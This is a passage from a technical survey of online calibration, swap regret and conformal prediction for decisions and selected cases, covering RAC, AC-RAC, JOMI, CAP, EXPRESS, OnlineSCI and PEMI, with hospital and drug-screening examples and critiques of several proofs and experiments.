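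Bechavod and colleagues also need the forecasts to be decision calibrated, meaning here that they are unbiased on each event "this agent chose action a from its remaining actions". The event depends on the agent's history as well as the forecast, which the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues allows. The swap-regret proof then needs almost no change. An action in the benchmark stays available in every round, so whenever the agent chose a different action, the benchmark action's predicted payoff was no higher than the chosen action's. With probability at least 1 − δ, total swap regret against replacement actions in the benchmark is of order |A|√(T ln(d|A|NT/δ)). The bound for the more permissive benchmark depends on |A| and T in the same way.

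Both elimination rules limit the violations from each action separately, which a bound on the overall total would not do. Under the strict rule, surgery could exceed a limit on complications only once, because the hospital would then stop performing it for good. If every treatment carries some risk, the hospital would eventually run out of treatments, so the guarantees assume that at least one action is in the benchmark. The other rule permits occasional complications, but a long run of rounds under the limit lowers an action's total, which allows a later run of violations, as with the conformal controller.

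The results extend to chosen subsets of rounds, such as hot days, when electricity may cost more. The agent keeps a separate list of remaining actions for each subset and chooses from all the lists that apply that day. An action that is too expensive on cold days can still be in the benchmark for hot days. Under the strict rule, the violation in any subset is at most |A| times the number of subsets, which is 50 for five actions and ten subsets.

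In a changing environment, there may be no single action that meets the constraints in every round. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) therefore compares the agent with a sequence of actions that may change over time. The proof controls regret on every unbroken stretch of rounds at once. Since 10,000 rounds contain about 50 million such stretches, a bound proportional to the number of stretches would be useless, and the new algorithm replaces this factor with its logarithm. The agents also no longer keep lists. They take the best action among those forecast to meet the constraints, which requires the constraint functions, like payoffs, to be linear in the outcome.

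### Outcomes that another action would have changed

All these theorems allow the adversary to react to earlier actions, so they still hold when a system influences its own future cases. But swap regret measures what other actions would have earned on the outcomes yₜ that occurred, so it doesn't account for how acting differently would have changed later outcomes.

Suppose a hospital chooses between quick and thorough care each day. A day is easy if the hospital gave thorough care the day before, and hard if it gave quick care, because patients come back sicker. The daily payoffs are:

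| Care | Easy day | Hard day |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 | 2 |
| Thorough | 5 | 1 |

If the hospital always gives quick care, every day after the first is hard and the hospital earns 2 a day. A forecaster who predicts "hard" each time is always right, so the forecasts are unbiased on every possible event. Swap regret is also zero, because thorough care would have earned only 1 on those hard days. But if the hospital had always given thorough care, the days would have been easy and it would have earned 5 a day.

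Here, keeping swap regret low even leads to the worse course. A hospital that always gives thorough care has a swap regret of 1 per day, because quick care would have earned 6 on the same easy days. Any method whose average swap regret vanishes must therefore choose quick care on almost every day. Policy regret compares the hospital's results with what would have happened under another course of action, so it would include the 3 per day lost through quick care.

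The constraint benchmarks replay outcomes in the same way. If thorough care would exceed a cost limit on a hard day, the strict rule drops it after the first such day, even though it would have prevented most of them. Conversely, if a hospital sends its difficult patients elsewhere, the swap regret and the constraint totals cover only the patients who stayed.

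## Prediction sets that hold for each action taken

Unbiased forecasts suit a hospital that wants the highest average payoff, but they do not limit how often a treatment turns out badly. The forecasts for surgery can be right on average even if a tenth of the patients do far worse than expected. Recent work explains when the max-min rule is the right protection against such outcomes, and tries to guarantee that protection separately for each treatment.

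### Promised payoffs

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a decision maker who chooses an action a(x) for each case and promises a minimum payoff ν(x). At most a share α of the promises may fail:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to maximize the average promise. Financial analysts call the payoff that a decision reaches with probability 1 − α its value at risk.

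Suppose the hospital knows only that its prediction sets have 95% coverage. For any given patient profile, it could then be that every patient has that profile and that the outcome is always the worst one in the set. No rule can therefore guarantee more than its action's worst payoff over the set. The max-min rule makes that payoff as high as possible, and its guarantee holds whenever the set contains the true outcome. This is a weak kind of optimality because rules are compared only on the least favourable profile. A rule that does equally well on that profile can tie with the max-min rule while choosing worse actions for other patients.

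A stronger result is that the best policy based on prediction sets is as good as the best policy of any kind. For any policy whose promised values ν(x) are achieved at least 95% of the time, the outcomes under which a patient's promise would hold form a prediction set. This set contains the true outcome exactly when the promise holds, so its coverage is also at least 95%. The max-min rule applied to this set gives a promised value of at least ν(x), because the original action already achieves that much on every outcome in the set.

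This is true only for a decision maker who doesn't care how bad the payoff is when a promise fails. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, study one who minimises expected loss. Their best rule takes an action's worst loss inside the set and adds α times the amount by which its worst loss outside the set is greater. In the surgery example, the max-min rule chooses monitoring for a patient with the set "benign", and would do so even if monitoring a malignant growth were worth −200 instead of 0. The expected payoff of monitoring could then be as low as 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 200 = −2.4. Surgery is worth at least 3, so Wang and Dobriban's rule would choose surgery.

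### A price for coverage

Kiyani and colleagues also work out which prediction sets allow the highest average promise. For each patient and each probability t, they find the highest payoff that some action reaches with probability at least t. With the original payoffs, a hospital treating a patient with a 90% risk of malignancy can promise 8 by monitoring and keep that promise with probability 10%, promise 5 by surgery and keep it with probability 90%, or promise 3 by surgery and keep it with certainty. The corresponding prediction sets contain only "benign", only "malignant", and both labels.

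The method then chooses the option with the highest value of promise + βt, where β is a single number that sets the weight on coverage. β is set to bring average coverage to 95%. For this patient, the set is "benign" if β is below 3.75, "malignant" if it is between 3.75 and 20, and both if it is above 20. An ordinary score threshold cannot produce this sequence, because raising the threshold never removes an outcome from the set.

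Risk-averse calibration (RAC) is the practical version. It uses a model's probabilities in place of the true ones and finds β from calibration data. For each possible outcome of a new case, RAC adds the case, labeled with that outcome, to the calibration set and finds the smallest β that gives 95% coverage over all n + 1 cases. It includes the outcome in the final set if the outcome belongs to the case's set at that β. For exchangeable data, this guarantees marginal coverage.

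On chest X-rays, best-responding to a calibrated model led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. RAC at α = 0.02 lowered this to under 10%, and the average payoff fell by less than 5%. In film recommendation, RAC at α = 0.05 recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, and the average payoff fell by 15%.

However, the average promise is a questionable goal because it counts every promise in full, even one that fails. Suppose the hospital in the first surgery example knows the malignancy rate of each group of its 1,000 patients. If it monitors the 900 low-risk patients with a promise of 8 and operates on the 100 high-risk patients with a promise of 5, the average promise is 7.7. As before, there are 18 misses in the low-risk group and 30 in the high-risk group, and the total of 48 is within the 50 that a 95% target allows.

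The hospital can raise the average to 7.725 by monitoring 45 of the high-risk patients with a promise of 8 and operating on the other 55 with a safe promise of 3. The expected number of misses is then 49.5, which meets the target. But each of the 45 monitored patients has a 70% chance of having a malignant growth that goes untreated. Monitoring gives each of them an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 4.4 from surgery.

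### Requiring the promise for each action

Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each action to future work and expected most of their results to carry over. Zhu and colleagues took up the problem in 2026. Their constraint is

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

For each action a, prediction sets must have coverage of at least 1 − α among the cases in which the max-min rule chooses a. This requirement plays the same role for cautious decision makers as decision calibration does for those who maximise the average payoff. It assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome being predicted, so a patient's diagnosis, for example, must be the same whichever treatment the hospital chooses. Zheng and Jin (2026) drop this assumption in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*.

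Prediction sets that meet the requirement still produce a valid policy, because a promise holds whenever the set contains the true outcome, so coverage for each action ensures that enough promises hold for that action. But turning a policy back into prediction sets no longer works as it did in the marginal case. If the hospital starts with a policy and builds each set from the outcomes under which the promise holds, the max-min rule may choose a different action on that set. This doesn't affect marginal coverage, which is measured over all patients regardless of their action. But it does move patients between action groups, and a group that loses patients whose outcomes are easy to cover may miss the target.

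Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe default action and a specialised action that is best for a few easy cases and bad for most others. A freely chosen policy can reserve the specialised action for the easy cases. When a prediction set determines the action, cases near the boundary between the two actions may need larger sets or may have to return to the default.

A numerical version shows how large the gap can be. A standard drug is worth 6 against every strain of an infection, while a specialised drug is worth 10 against strain A, 5 against strain B and 0 against strain C. One hundred patients each have a 90% chance of strain A and a 10% chance of strain C, and another hundred certainly have strain B. A free policy can give everyone the specialised drug and promise 10 to the first hundred and 5 to the second. On average, the promise holds for 190 of the 200 patients,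 exactly 95%, and the average promise is 7.5.

Non-empty prediction sets cannot match this. The max-min rule chooses the specialised drug only if the set is "A", since including either of the other strains would lower the drug's worst payoff below 6. That set has 90% coverage for the first hundred patients and none for the second hundred, so no group on the specialised drug can reach 95%. Everyone therefore gets the standard drug, and the average promise is 6. The free policy does better only by giving the second hundred a drug that is worse for them than the standard one, so that their reliable outcomes offset the failures in the first hundred.

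Prediction sets do not always prevent such tricks. In the plan that monitors 45 high-risk patients, the monitoring group has 49.5 expected misses among 945 patients, or 5.2%. To reach 95% coverage for each action, the hospital has to move only four of the 45 to surgery. The other 41 can still be monitored because the 900 low-risk patients in the same group keep the miss rate at 4.96%. The average promise is then 7.7, compared with at most about 7.5 if the hospital operated on all hundred high-risk patients. The best sets under the action-conditional guarantee therefore leave dozens of high-risk patients without surgery.

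### One multiplier for each action

Zhu and colleagues find their sets by replacing the single price β with a multiplier λₐ for each action. If action a supports a promise with probability t, the value of that option is

promise + λₐ(t − (1 − α)).

For each patient, the method chooses the option with the highest value. With a single multiplier, subtracting 1 − α lowers every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. With separate multipliers, the subtraction favours placing easy cases in a group whose coverage would otherwise fall short of its target. If surgery's multiplier is 20, operating on a patient whose set contains both diagnoses adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to surgery's value. This can tip the choice towards surgery even when monitoring offers a slightly better promise. The objective therefore builds some dilution into the optimal solution.

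The practical algorithm is action-conditional risk-averse calibration, or AC-RAC. It needs a separate score for each action, which is the smallest λₐ at which the set for that action contains the outcome. For the patient with a 90% risk, surgery's set is "malignant" while λ is below 20 and contains both diagnoses from then on. The surgery score is therefore 0 for "malignant" and 20 for "benign". Once the action is fixed, the set contains the true outcome exactly when λₐ is at least as large as the outcome's score. This turns a complicated set into a simple threshold. AC-RAC then handles a new case as follows:

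1. It adds the new case to the n calibration cases with one possible outcome as a trial.
2. It starts all multipliers at zero and works out the action and the set for each of the n + 1 cases.
3. It measures the coverage pₐ among the cases with each action a, and the share qₐ of cases that get that action. It then changes λₐ by −ηqₐ(pₐ − (1 − α)), without letting it fall below zero, so that the multiplier rises when coverage is too low.
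4. It recomputes the actions and sets and repeats the third step a fixed number of times.
5. It keeps the trial outcome if the new case's set contains it, and then tries the next outcome.
6. It applies the max-min rule to all the outcomes it has kept.

The update in the third step is gradient descent on the pinball loss, with each case's multiplier as the threshold. It extends Gibbs and colleagues' method for fixed groups, but here the groups change with the multipliers.

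The multiplier for a rare action changes slowly because its update is proportional to qₐ. The X-ray experiment below used η = 5 and 300 steps. With those settings, if 1% of cases receive an action and its coverage is 10 percentage points too low, its multiplier rises by only 1.5 in total, on a scale where payoffs go up to 10.

### The theorem and its proof

For exchangeable data, the main theorem of Zhu and colleagues states that coverage is at least 1 − α among the cases in which the max-min rule, applied to the final set, chooses action a. If the cases are also independent and the scores continuous, coverage is at most

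1 − α + |A|/((n + 1)P(a)),

where |A| is the number of actions and P(a) is the probability of action a. This has the same form as the bound for fixed groups, with actions in place of groups.

The proof uses the trial with the new case's true outcome. At the minimum of the pinball loss, the upward and downward pressure on each multiplier should balance, so coverage among the n + 1 cases is at least 95% for each action. The new case is exchangeable with the others, so it has the same coverage on average.

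This argument does not fully establish the theorem. The proof considers the action that the new case gets in the trial with its true outcome, which nobody knows when the decision is due. The hospital acts on the final set, which combines results from several trials with different multipliers. The appendix does not show that the two actions are the same.

The action in the trial with the true diagnosis can differ from the action the hospital takes. Suppose a patient has a benign growth. The trial with "benign" gives a set containing only "benign" and leads to monitoring, while the trial with "malignant" gives a set with both diagnoses and leads to surgery. The final set contains both, so the hospital operates, but the patient counts in the proof as a successful monitoring case. If enough such patients leave the monitoring group, its coverage can fall below 95%. With many calibration cases,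 one trial outcome hardly changes the multipliers, so the two actions should differ only for borderline patients. The problem is more serious for a rare action, where a few patients can change coverage by several percentage points.

The balancing step is also doubtful. A small change in a multiplier can move a case to a different action, with a different multiplier and score, so the loss can jump. If the minimum falls at a jump, the pressures there do not have to balance. The appendix's proof that the algorithm reaches the minimum uses an inequality that holds for convex functions, but a function with such jumps is generally not convex. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink over time, whereas the experiments report a single fixed learning rate. The result is therefore best read as a good approximation for common actions, and its exact form remains unproved.

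### How tight the bound is for rare actions

The X-ray experiment had four actions and used 10% of the images for calibration. The test set was 20% and contained 4,234 images, so the calibration set had about 2,117. AC-RAC's rarest action was antibiotics, at 1.11% of test cases. The slack in the upper bound for this action is

4/(2,118 × 0.0111) = 0.17.

The bound therefore allows coverage of up to 112%, which is no restriction. It also places no restriction on coverage for quarantine, which 2.72% of cases received, because the slack there is 6.9 percentage points. The bound limits coverage to 98.9% for "no action", which 4.87% of cases received, and to 95.2% for additional testing, which 91.31% received.

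An upper bound on coverage matters because a method can always reach 95% by making its sets too large. With four actions and a 95% target, the bound falls below 100% only when an action occurs about 80 times in the calibration data. For an action taken on 1.11% of images, this requires about 7,200 calibration images. Bringing the bound within one percentage point of the target requires about 36,000.

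Even this assumes that the multiplier is above zero. If an action's coverage exceeds the target when its multiplier is zero, the algorithm cannot lower the multiplier further, and coverage can stay above the bound.

### Chest X-rays

Zhu and colleagues took their X-ray test from Kiyani and colleagues. A neural network classified images into four diagnoses, and the payoffs came from a table that the earlier team had generated with ChatGPT:

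| Action | Payoff if normal | Payoff if pneumonia | Payoff if COVID-19 | Payoff if lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

With these payoffs, the max-min rule chooses additional testing for nearly every set. It chooses quarantine only if the set is exactly "COVID-19", antibiotics only if it is exactly "pneumonia", and no action only if it is exactly "normal". Coverage for quarantine is therefore the share of quarantined patients who have COVID-19, which must be at least 95% under the guarantee.

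The researchers compared AC-RAC with RAC, with two ordinary conformal methods, and with the best response to decision-calibrated forecasts. One conformal method scores a label by one minus its probability, and the other by the total probability of all the labels that the model considers more likely. At α = 0.05, the methods used the actions as follows:

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing | Mean set size |
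|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RAC | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% | 3.373 |
| RAC | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% | 3.252 |
| Label probability | 4.72% | 0.14% | 0% | 95.13% | 2.468 |
| Cumulative probability | 12.45% | 0.52% | 0% | 87.03% | 2.419 |
| Best response | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% | none |

Zhu and colleagues found that, over 40 random seeds, only AC-RAC had valid coverage for every action. Its worst-case payoff was slightly lower than RAC's but higher than the two ordinary methods'. AC-RAC made critical errors, where the chosen action has a very bad outcome, in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for RAC.

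The other methods never chose quarantine, so their error rate for it is undefined. An action-conditional guarantee does not rule this out, because it holds automatically for an action that is never taken. AC-RAC did choose quarantine in 115 of the 4,234 test cases, but its theorem did not require it to.

AC-RAC also achieved its safety largely by ordering more tests. According to *COVID‑19 detection from chest X-ray images using transfer learning*, the database contains 10,192 normal images, 3,616 with COVID-19, 1,345 with viral pneumonia and 6,012 with lung opacity. Nearly half the patients were therefore healthy, but AC-RAC sent 91% for more tests. A hospital that tested everyone would average a payoff of about 6.6 out of 10 and never leave a sick patient without any action. If its prediction sets always contained all four diagnoses, it would also have perfect coverage.

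The sets were not very informative, since they contained an average of 3.373 of the four diagnoses. Antibiotics, quarantine and no action each require a set with a single diagnosis, so the sets that led to testing must have averaged about 3.6 diagnoses.

Zhu and colleagues argue that AC-RAC is not excessively cautious because its sets were only 3.7% larger than RAC's. But the reported figures for RAC are inconsistent. In the table, 31.6% of RAC's decisions were for no action or antibiotics, which require sets with one diagnosis. Even if every other set had contained four diagnoses, the mean size would have been at most 3.05, not 3.252. At least one of these figures must come from a different run or use a different definition, so the comparison is weak evidence for their claim.

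The neural network also seems to have been poor at recognising COVID-19. About 17% of the images showed COVID-19, but the best-response policy never chose quarantine, which has the highest expected payoff whenever the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 75%. The calibrated forecasts therefore never put that probability above 75%. A better network would probably give smaller sets and lead to specific treatments more often, but the experiment cannot show how AC-RAC would then compare with the other methods.

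### Rare actions, films and larger sets of actions

In another test on the X-rays, Zhu and colleagues made one action progressively rarer in the calibration data, from 5.3% to 0.1%. AC-RAC's coverage for that action stayed between 92.7% and 93.4%, which was closer to the 95% target than RAC's constant 87.1% but still below it. AC-RAC's overall coverage was also slightly too low, at 94.5 to 94.6%. Sampling error or unfinished optimisation could explain shortfalls of this size.

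The stability of the results is harder to explain. If the percentages are shares of the calibration images, 0.1% is about two images. With so few cases, 95% coverage is possible only if every set contains the true label, so an exact version of the algorithm would have had 100% coverage for the rarest action. Something else must explain the reported 93.4%, most likely the network's scores, which the researchers kept fixed throughout.

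The film experiment used MovieLens, a set of users' film ratings from 1 to 5. The payoff was the rating minus 3 for recommending a film and 0 for not recommending it. AC-RAC was the only method that kept miscoverage at or below the target for both actions. Its average payoff stayed within 5% of RAC's, and it recommended substantially fewer films that users disliked. Coverage matters only for the recommended films, because the payoff for the others does not depend on their ratings, apart from a small term that the researchers added to break ties. For films that are not recommended, the promise is therefore practically certain to hold even if the prediction set is wrong. The guarantee still requires 95% coverage for these films, which can make their sets larger without making any decision safer.

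Zhu and colleagues also extended the X-ray payoffs by hand to include more actions:

| Actions available | Actions used by AC-RAC | Actions used by RAC | AC-RAC critical errors | RAC critical errors | AC-RAC mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.35% | 3.99% | 3.373 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.21% | 3.35% | 3.042 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.21% | 4.02% | 3.643 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.21% | 4.70% | 3.415 |

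AC-RAC's critical errors stayed rare, and its sets did not grow steadily with the number of actions. The upper bound on coverage loosens much faster as actions are added. With K equally common actions and n calibration cases, the bound is K²/(n + 1) above the target coverage. For 2,117 calibration images, this gap is 4.7 percentage points with ten actions and 5.7 with eleven, so beyond ten actions the bound no longer excludes 100% coverage. For continuous choices such as a drug dose, Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing the range into steps and treating each step as an action. Halving the width of the steps doubles the number of actions and makes each half as common, so a hospital needs four times as many calibration cases to keep the same gap.

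## Coverage for the cases a system selects

A guarantee for every action needs enough calibration cases for each action, including the rare ones, but many users don't need a guarantee that broad. For example, a laboratory that screens thousands of drug candidates follows up only a few, and it mainly wants reliable prediction sets for those. The conditioning event is then the laboratory's selection of a candidate, which is endogenous because it depends on the model's predictions and often on the other candidates.

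### Why ordinary prediction sets fail for selected cases

Suppose 1,000 compounds each bind to a protein with a true strength of 5, and a model's predictions are spread evenly between 4 and 6. The absolute errors are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so split conformal prediction at 95% gives an interval of plus or minus 0.95 around each prediction. These intervals exclude the true value for the 25 highest and 25 lowest predictions. If a laboratory selects the 50 compounds with the highest predictions, they include the 25 worst overestimates, so coverage among them is 50%, and if it selects only the top 25, coverage is zero.

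The effect can be just as large in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data with a tolerated error rate of 1%. More than 30% of the prediction sets that contained only "active" were wrong, and these sets identify the compounds a chemist would want to pursue. If overall coverage was on target, such sets can have made up only about 3% of the total, so their errors hardly affected average coverage.

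### Calibrating on cases that could swap places

Jin and Ren's method, joint Mondrian conformal inference (JOMI), gives each selected candidate its own calibration set. It takes four steps:

1. It swaps the candidate with one of the calibration cases, so that the calibration case takes the candidate's place among the new cases.
2. It runs the selection rule again on the swapped data.
3. If the rule selects the case that is now in the candidate's place, JOMI adds that calibration case to a reference set. It repeats this for every calibration case.
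4. It computes the candidate's threshold from the scores in the reference set, using the same ranking formula as split conformal prediction.

When the laboratory selects the 50 highest predictions, the reference set contains every calibration compound whose prediction is above the highest rejected prediction, which is about 5.9 in the example. With 1,000 calibration compounds, about 50 qualify, and their errors all lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.996, which restores 95% coverage among the selected compounds. The intervals become only 5% wider because no error in this example can exceed 1.

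The swap restores exchangeability. Before the selection, the candidate is equally likely to be any member of the pool of calibration cases plus itself. Learning that the laboratory selected it rules out every member that the rule would not have selected in the candidate's place. The remaining members, which are the reference set plus the candidate, are still equally likely, so the candidate's score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The argument requires that the order of the calibration cases doesn't affect the selection.

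Without tied scores, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + the size of the reference set), or about 2 percentage points when the set has 50 cases. Small reference sets are a more serious problem. If the laboratory selects only the top ten of its 1,000 compounds, the reference set has about ten members, too few for a finite 95% interval.

Some selection rules also use the outcomes in the calibration data. The swap then requires the candidate's own outcome, which is not yet known, so JOMI tries each possible outcome in turn. JOMI always requires a rule that a computer can rerun on altered data, which excludes selection by a chemist's intuition.

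JOMI avoids the feedback loop between sets and actions by building the final sets after the selection is complete. For example, a hospital might select patients whose preliminary interval for their stay in intensive care is at most five days wide. JOMI may then widen some of these intervals beyond five days. If the hospital drops those patients, it has made a new selection, and the guarantee no longer applies to the patients who remain.

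### Tests on drug and hospital data

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. They selected between 20 and 15,000 compounds with the highest or lowest predictions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With the cumulative-probability score, ordinary prediction sets missed the true label too often for the compounds with the lowest predictions and too rarely for those with the highest. The reverse happened when the score was one minus the label's probability. JOMI met the coverage target for both groups with both scores.

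At a tolerated error rate of 80%, the ordinary method gave the lowest-ranked compounds empty sets, which cannot contain the true outcome. Overall coverage was still on target because the sets for the other compounds contained the true outcome often enough to compensate.

Jin and Ren also tried harder selection rules. In one test, an optimiser chose drug-protein pairs to maximise predicted benefit within a budget, using simulated development costs. In another, they selected intensive-care patients with short preliminary intervals, as in the hospital example. Ordinary sets missed too often in both tests, while JOMI's longer sets reached the target coverage. With 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 new ones, JOMI can need up to six million reruns of the selection rule, but they derive shortcuts for the most common rules.

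All these experiments split the data at random, so the data points are exchangeable by design. The experiments confirm that the method works when its exchangeability assumption holds, but they don't test what happens when a laboratory moves on to a new family of compounds.

### Three guarantees that can disagree

Weak selection-conditional coverage requires that, when the system selects a case, its prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Strong selection-conditional coverage requires this separately for different kinds of selection, such as selections of one case and selections of two. The false coverage rate is the share of misses among the selected cases in each batch, averaged over batches. A batch with no selected cases counts as zero.

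Jin and Ren give an example in which weak coverage holds but the false coverage rate is too high. With α = 10%, it is equivalent to a laboratory screening 1,100 batches of two compounds each. In 900 batches the laboratory selects both compounds, and their sets contain every outcome. In 100 batches it selects only the first compound and in another 100 only the second, and the set is empty each time. Each compound is therefore selected 1,000 times and has a wrong set 100 times, so weak coverage is exactly 90% for both. But in 200 of the 1,100 batches the only selected compound has a wrong set, so the false coverage rate is 18%.

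The false coverage rate can mislead in the other direction. If each batch has one compound, the laboratory selects it in 10% of batches, and the selected compound's set always misses, the false coverage rate is only 10%.

| Example | Miss rate given selection (weak) | Highest miss rate for any number selected (strong) | False coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compounds per batch | 10% | 100% | 18% |
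| One compound per batch | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Strong coverage for each possible number of selected cases implies both of the other guarantees. JOMI can provide it by adding a calibration case to the reference set only if the swap also leaves the number of selected cases unchanged. This condition can make the reference set smaller, but not when the laboratory always selects the same number of cases, because every swap then meets it.

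### Selections that depend on earlier ones

Candidates often arrive one at a time, and a laboratory with limited capacity may become more demanding after it accepts one. For example, it might select a compound if its predicted strength reaches a threshold, which is 6 on the first day, 9 on the day after a selection and 4 on the day after a rejection. Suppose compounds A, B and C arrive on successive days with predicted strengths of 7, 5 and 8. The laboratory selects A, rejects B and selects C.

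If the laboratory builds a set for C by calibrating on all earlier compounds that pass today's bar, C is not exchangeable with A and B, because the decisions on those two helped determine the bar and C had no influence on it. Swapping C with an earlier compound can change a past decision, and so every later bar.

*CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more careful rule. It keeps an earlier compound if that compound passes today's threshold and if today's compound, judged on the earlier day, would have received the same decision as the earlier one did. Swapping the two compounds then leaves all the decisions unchanged. In one simulated run with a tolerated error rate of 10%, ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value for 20.95% of the selected cases, and CAP's intervals missed it for 7.62%. The paper also claimed to prove exact selection-conditional coverage.

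Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found an error in that claim. CAP checks each earlier case against today's case separately, but the ranking argument requires the whole group to stay the same whichever member comes last. In the example, CAP keeps both A and B as calibration cases for C. A passes because the laboratory would also have selected C on day one, and B passes because it would have rejected C on day two. If B and C trade places, the decisions stay the same, but CAP drops A because the laboratory would have rejected B on day one. That leaves only C as a calibration case for B.

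The error in the proof also matters in practice. In a simulation with 30 earlier cases and a million runs, CAP missed the selected cases more than the tolerated 40% of the time, as did both calibrating on every earlier case and calibrating only on those that passed today's rule.

### Matching every past decision

Sale and Ramdas's repair, EXPRESS, keeps an earlier case only if it passes today's rule and would have received the same decision as today's case on every past day. The cases it keeps are interchangeable because reordering them cannot change any decision. For compound C, EXPRESS keeps A and drops B, because on day one the laboratory would have selected C but not B.

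This gives a strong form of coverage, conditional on the entire sequence of past decisions. It also keeps the false coverage rate at or below α at all times, as long as the selection rule uses only past decisions and the current features.

However, EXPRESS can run out of calibration cases because every new day adds a condition. In the simulation with 30 earlier cases, it had the shortest median interval of all the methods, but 17.7% of its intervals were infinite. This was with a lenient target of 60% coverage, which needs only two calibration cases for a finite interval, whereas 95% coverage needs 19.

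Sale and Ramdas offer two variants that produce fewer infinite intervals. One checks only the last k days and ignores older cases. The other also uses offline data (labelled cases from before the screening began). It builds one interval with EXPRESS and another from the offline cases that pass today's rule, and reports where the two overlap. To keep the guarantee, it splits the error allowance between the two intervals. With a 40% allowance and a horizon of 100 rounds, for example, EXPRESS gets 36% and the offline interval gets 4%. Pooling the two groups of calibration cases instead would break exchangeability again.

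An older method, LORD-CI, introduced by Weinstein and Ramdas in 2020, controls the false coverage rate by widening every interval. It assigns an error allowance to each round, and the sum of these allowances divided by the number of selections so far must stay at or below α. If the laboratory selects one compound in ten and α is 10%, the average allowance is at most 1%, because rejected compounds also use up allowance. In Bao and colleagues' simulated run, LORD-CI's intervals were very wide and missed the true value only 1.59% of the time.

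### Learning only from selected rounds

OnlineSCI, by Humbert and colleagues, updates its threshold only after a selection, and its long-run bound does not require exchangeable data. It corrects a problem with adaptive conformal inference, which counts errors over all rounds and so can miss more often than its target on the selected cases. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a doctor looks only at prediction sets with a single label. A set with both labels can't miss, so if half the sets contain both and none are empty, an overall error rate of 10% means 20% among the sets the doctor sees. Humbert and colleagues tested both methods on a series of electricity prices, reporting intervals only after a low price. The miss rate of adaptive conformal inference was far above the 10% target, and OnlineSCI's was close to it.

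A correct long-run average can hide large swings, so Humbert and colleagues also study the instantaneous error rate, the probability of a miss on the current case given that the system selected it and everything that happened before. To stabilize this rate, OnlineSCI reduces its step size as selections accumulate. By default, the step after j selections is proportional to j^(−3/4). For independent cases from one population, and under some smoothness conditions, the gap between the instantaneous error rate and α then shrinks at about 1/t^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

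Smaller steps weaken the bound for arbitrary sequences. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the first step is 1, the miss rate among N selected cases can exceed α by up to 2/N^(1/4), which is 20 percentage points after 10,000 selections. With a constant step of 0.05, the excess after 10,000 selections is at most 0.2 points. The convergence result does not apply when the system influences its own future cases, so a user who expects such influence has reason to prefer the constant step.

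### Reordering the whole history

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, replace swaps with complete reorderings. Their method, permutation-based Mondrian conformal inference (PEMI), handles a selected case as follows:

1. It gives today's case one possible outcome as a trial.
2. It draws a number of random orders of all the cases so far, including today's.
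3. It replays the selection rule from the start on each order, and keeps the orders in which the rule selects whichever case comes last. It always keeps the actual order.
4. It includes the trial outcome in the prediction set if, in more than a share α of the kept orders, the last case has a score at least as high as today's case.

For exchangeable data, every order of the same cases is equally likely. Given that the rule selected the last case, the actual order is equally likely to be any order in which the rule would select the last case. Coverage among selected cases is therefore at least 1 − α for any selection rule, including one that uses earlier outcomes, and for any number of random orders.

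Compounds A, B and C have six possible orders, four of which lead to a selection on day three. B comes last in two of these, and A and C in one each, so a selected third compound is twice as likely to be B as C. PEMI therefore counts B's score twice, whereas EXPRESS drops B. At a 60% target, PEMI's interval for C is as wide as the larger of A's and B's errors. EXPRESS gives an infinite interval because it has only A's score left.

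Zheng and Jin compared the methods on 30,060 drug–protein pairs, with a 60% coverage target and 10,000 runs of 200 rounds each. The selection threshold rose with every pair selected. Coverage stayed well below the target for ordinary conformal sets, and close to it or above for PEMI. PEMI's sets were always finite once it had about 40 labelled cases, whereas the median length of EXPRESS's sets was infinite after round 180. Coverage for one setting of OnlineSCI stayed near the target throughout, while another setting fell far short early on and a third was too conservative and never converged.

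The result for EXPRESS is hard to reconcile with the rule as printed. If the threshold only rises, any earlier pair that passes the current threshold would also have passed all previous thresholds, so EXPRESS should keep all such pairs. Sale and Ramdas used the opposite rule, which selects cases below a rising threshold, and under that rule EXPRESS loses cases over time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much PEMI improves on EXPRESS under the printed rule.

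PEMI's clearer advantage is that it handles selection rules outside the scope of EXPRESS. It met the coverage target when selection depended on recent predictions, on disagreement between three models, or on earlier outcomes, though its sets were moderately larger than ordinary ones. Rare selections remain difficult because few random orders lead to them. If only one order in 1,000 does, 1,000 random orders provide about one comparison. In a test with a very strict selection rule, PEMI's coverage was valid, but many of its sets were infinite in the early rounds.

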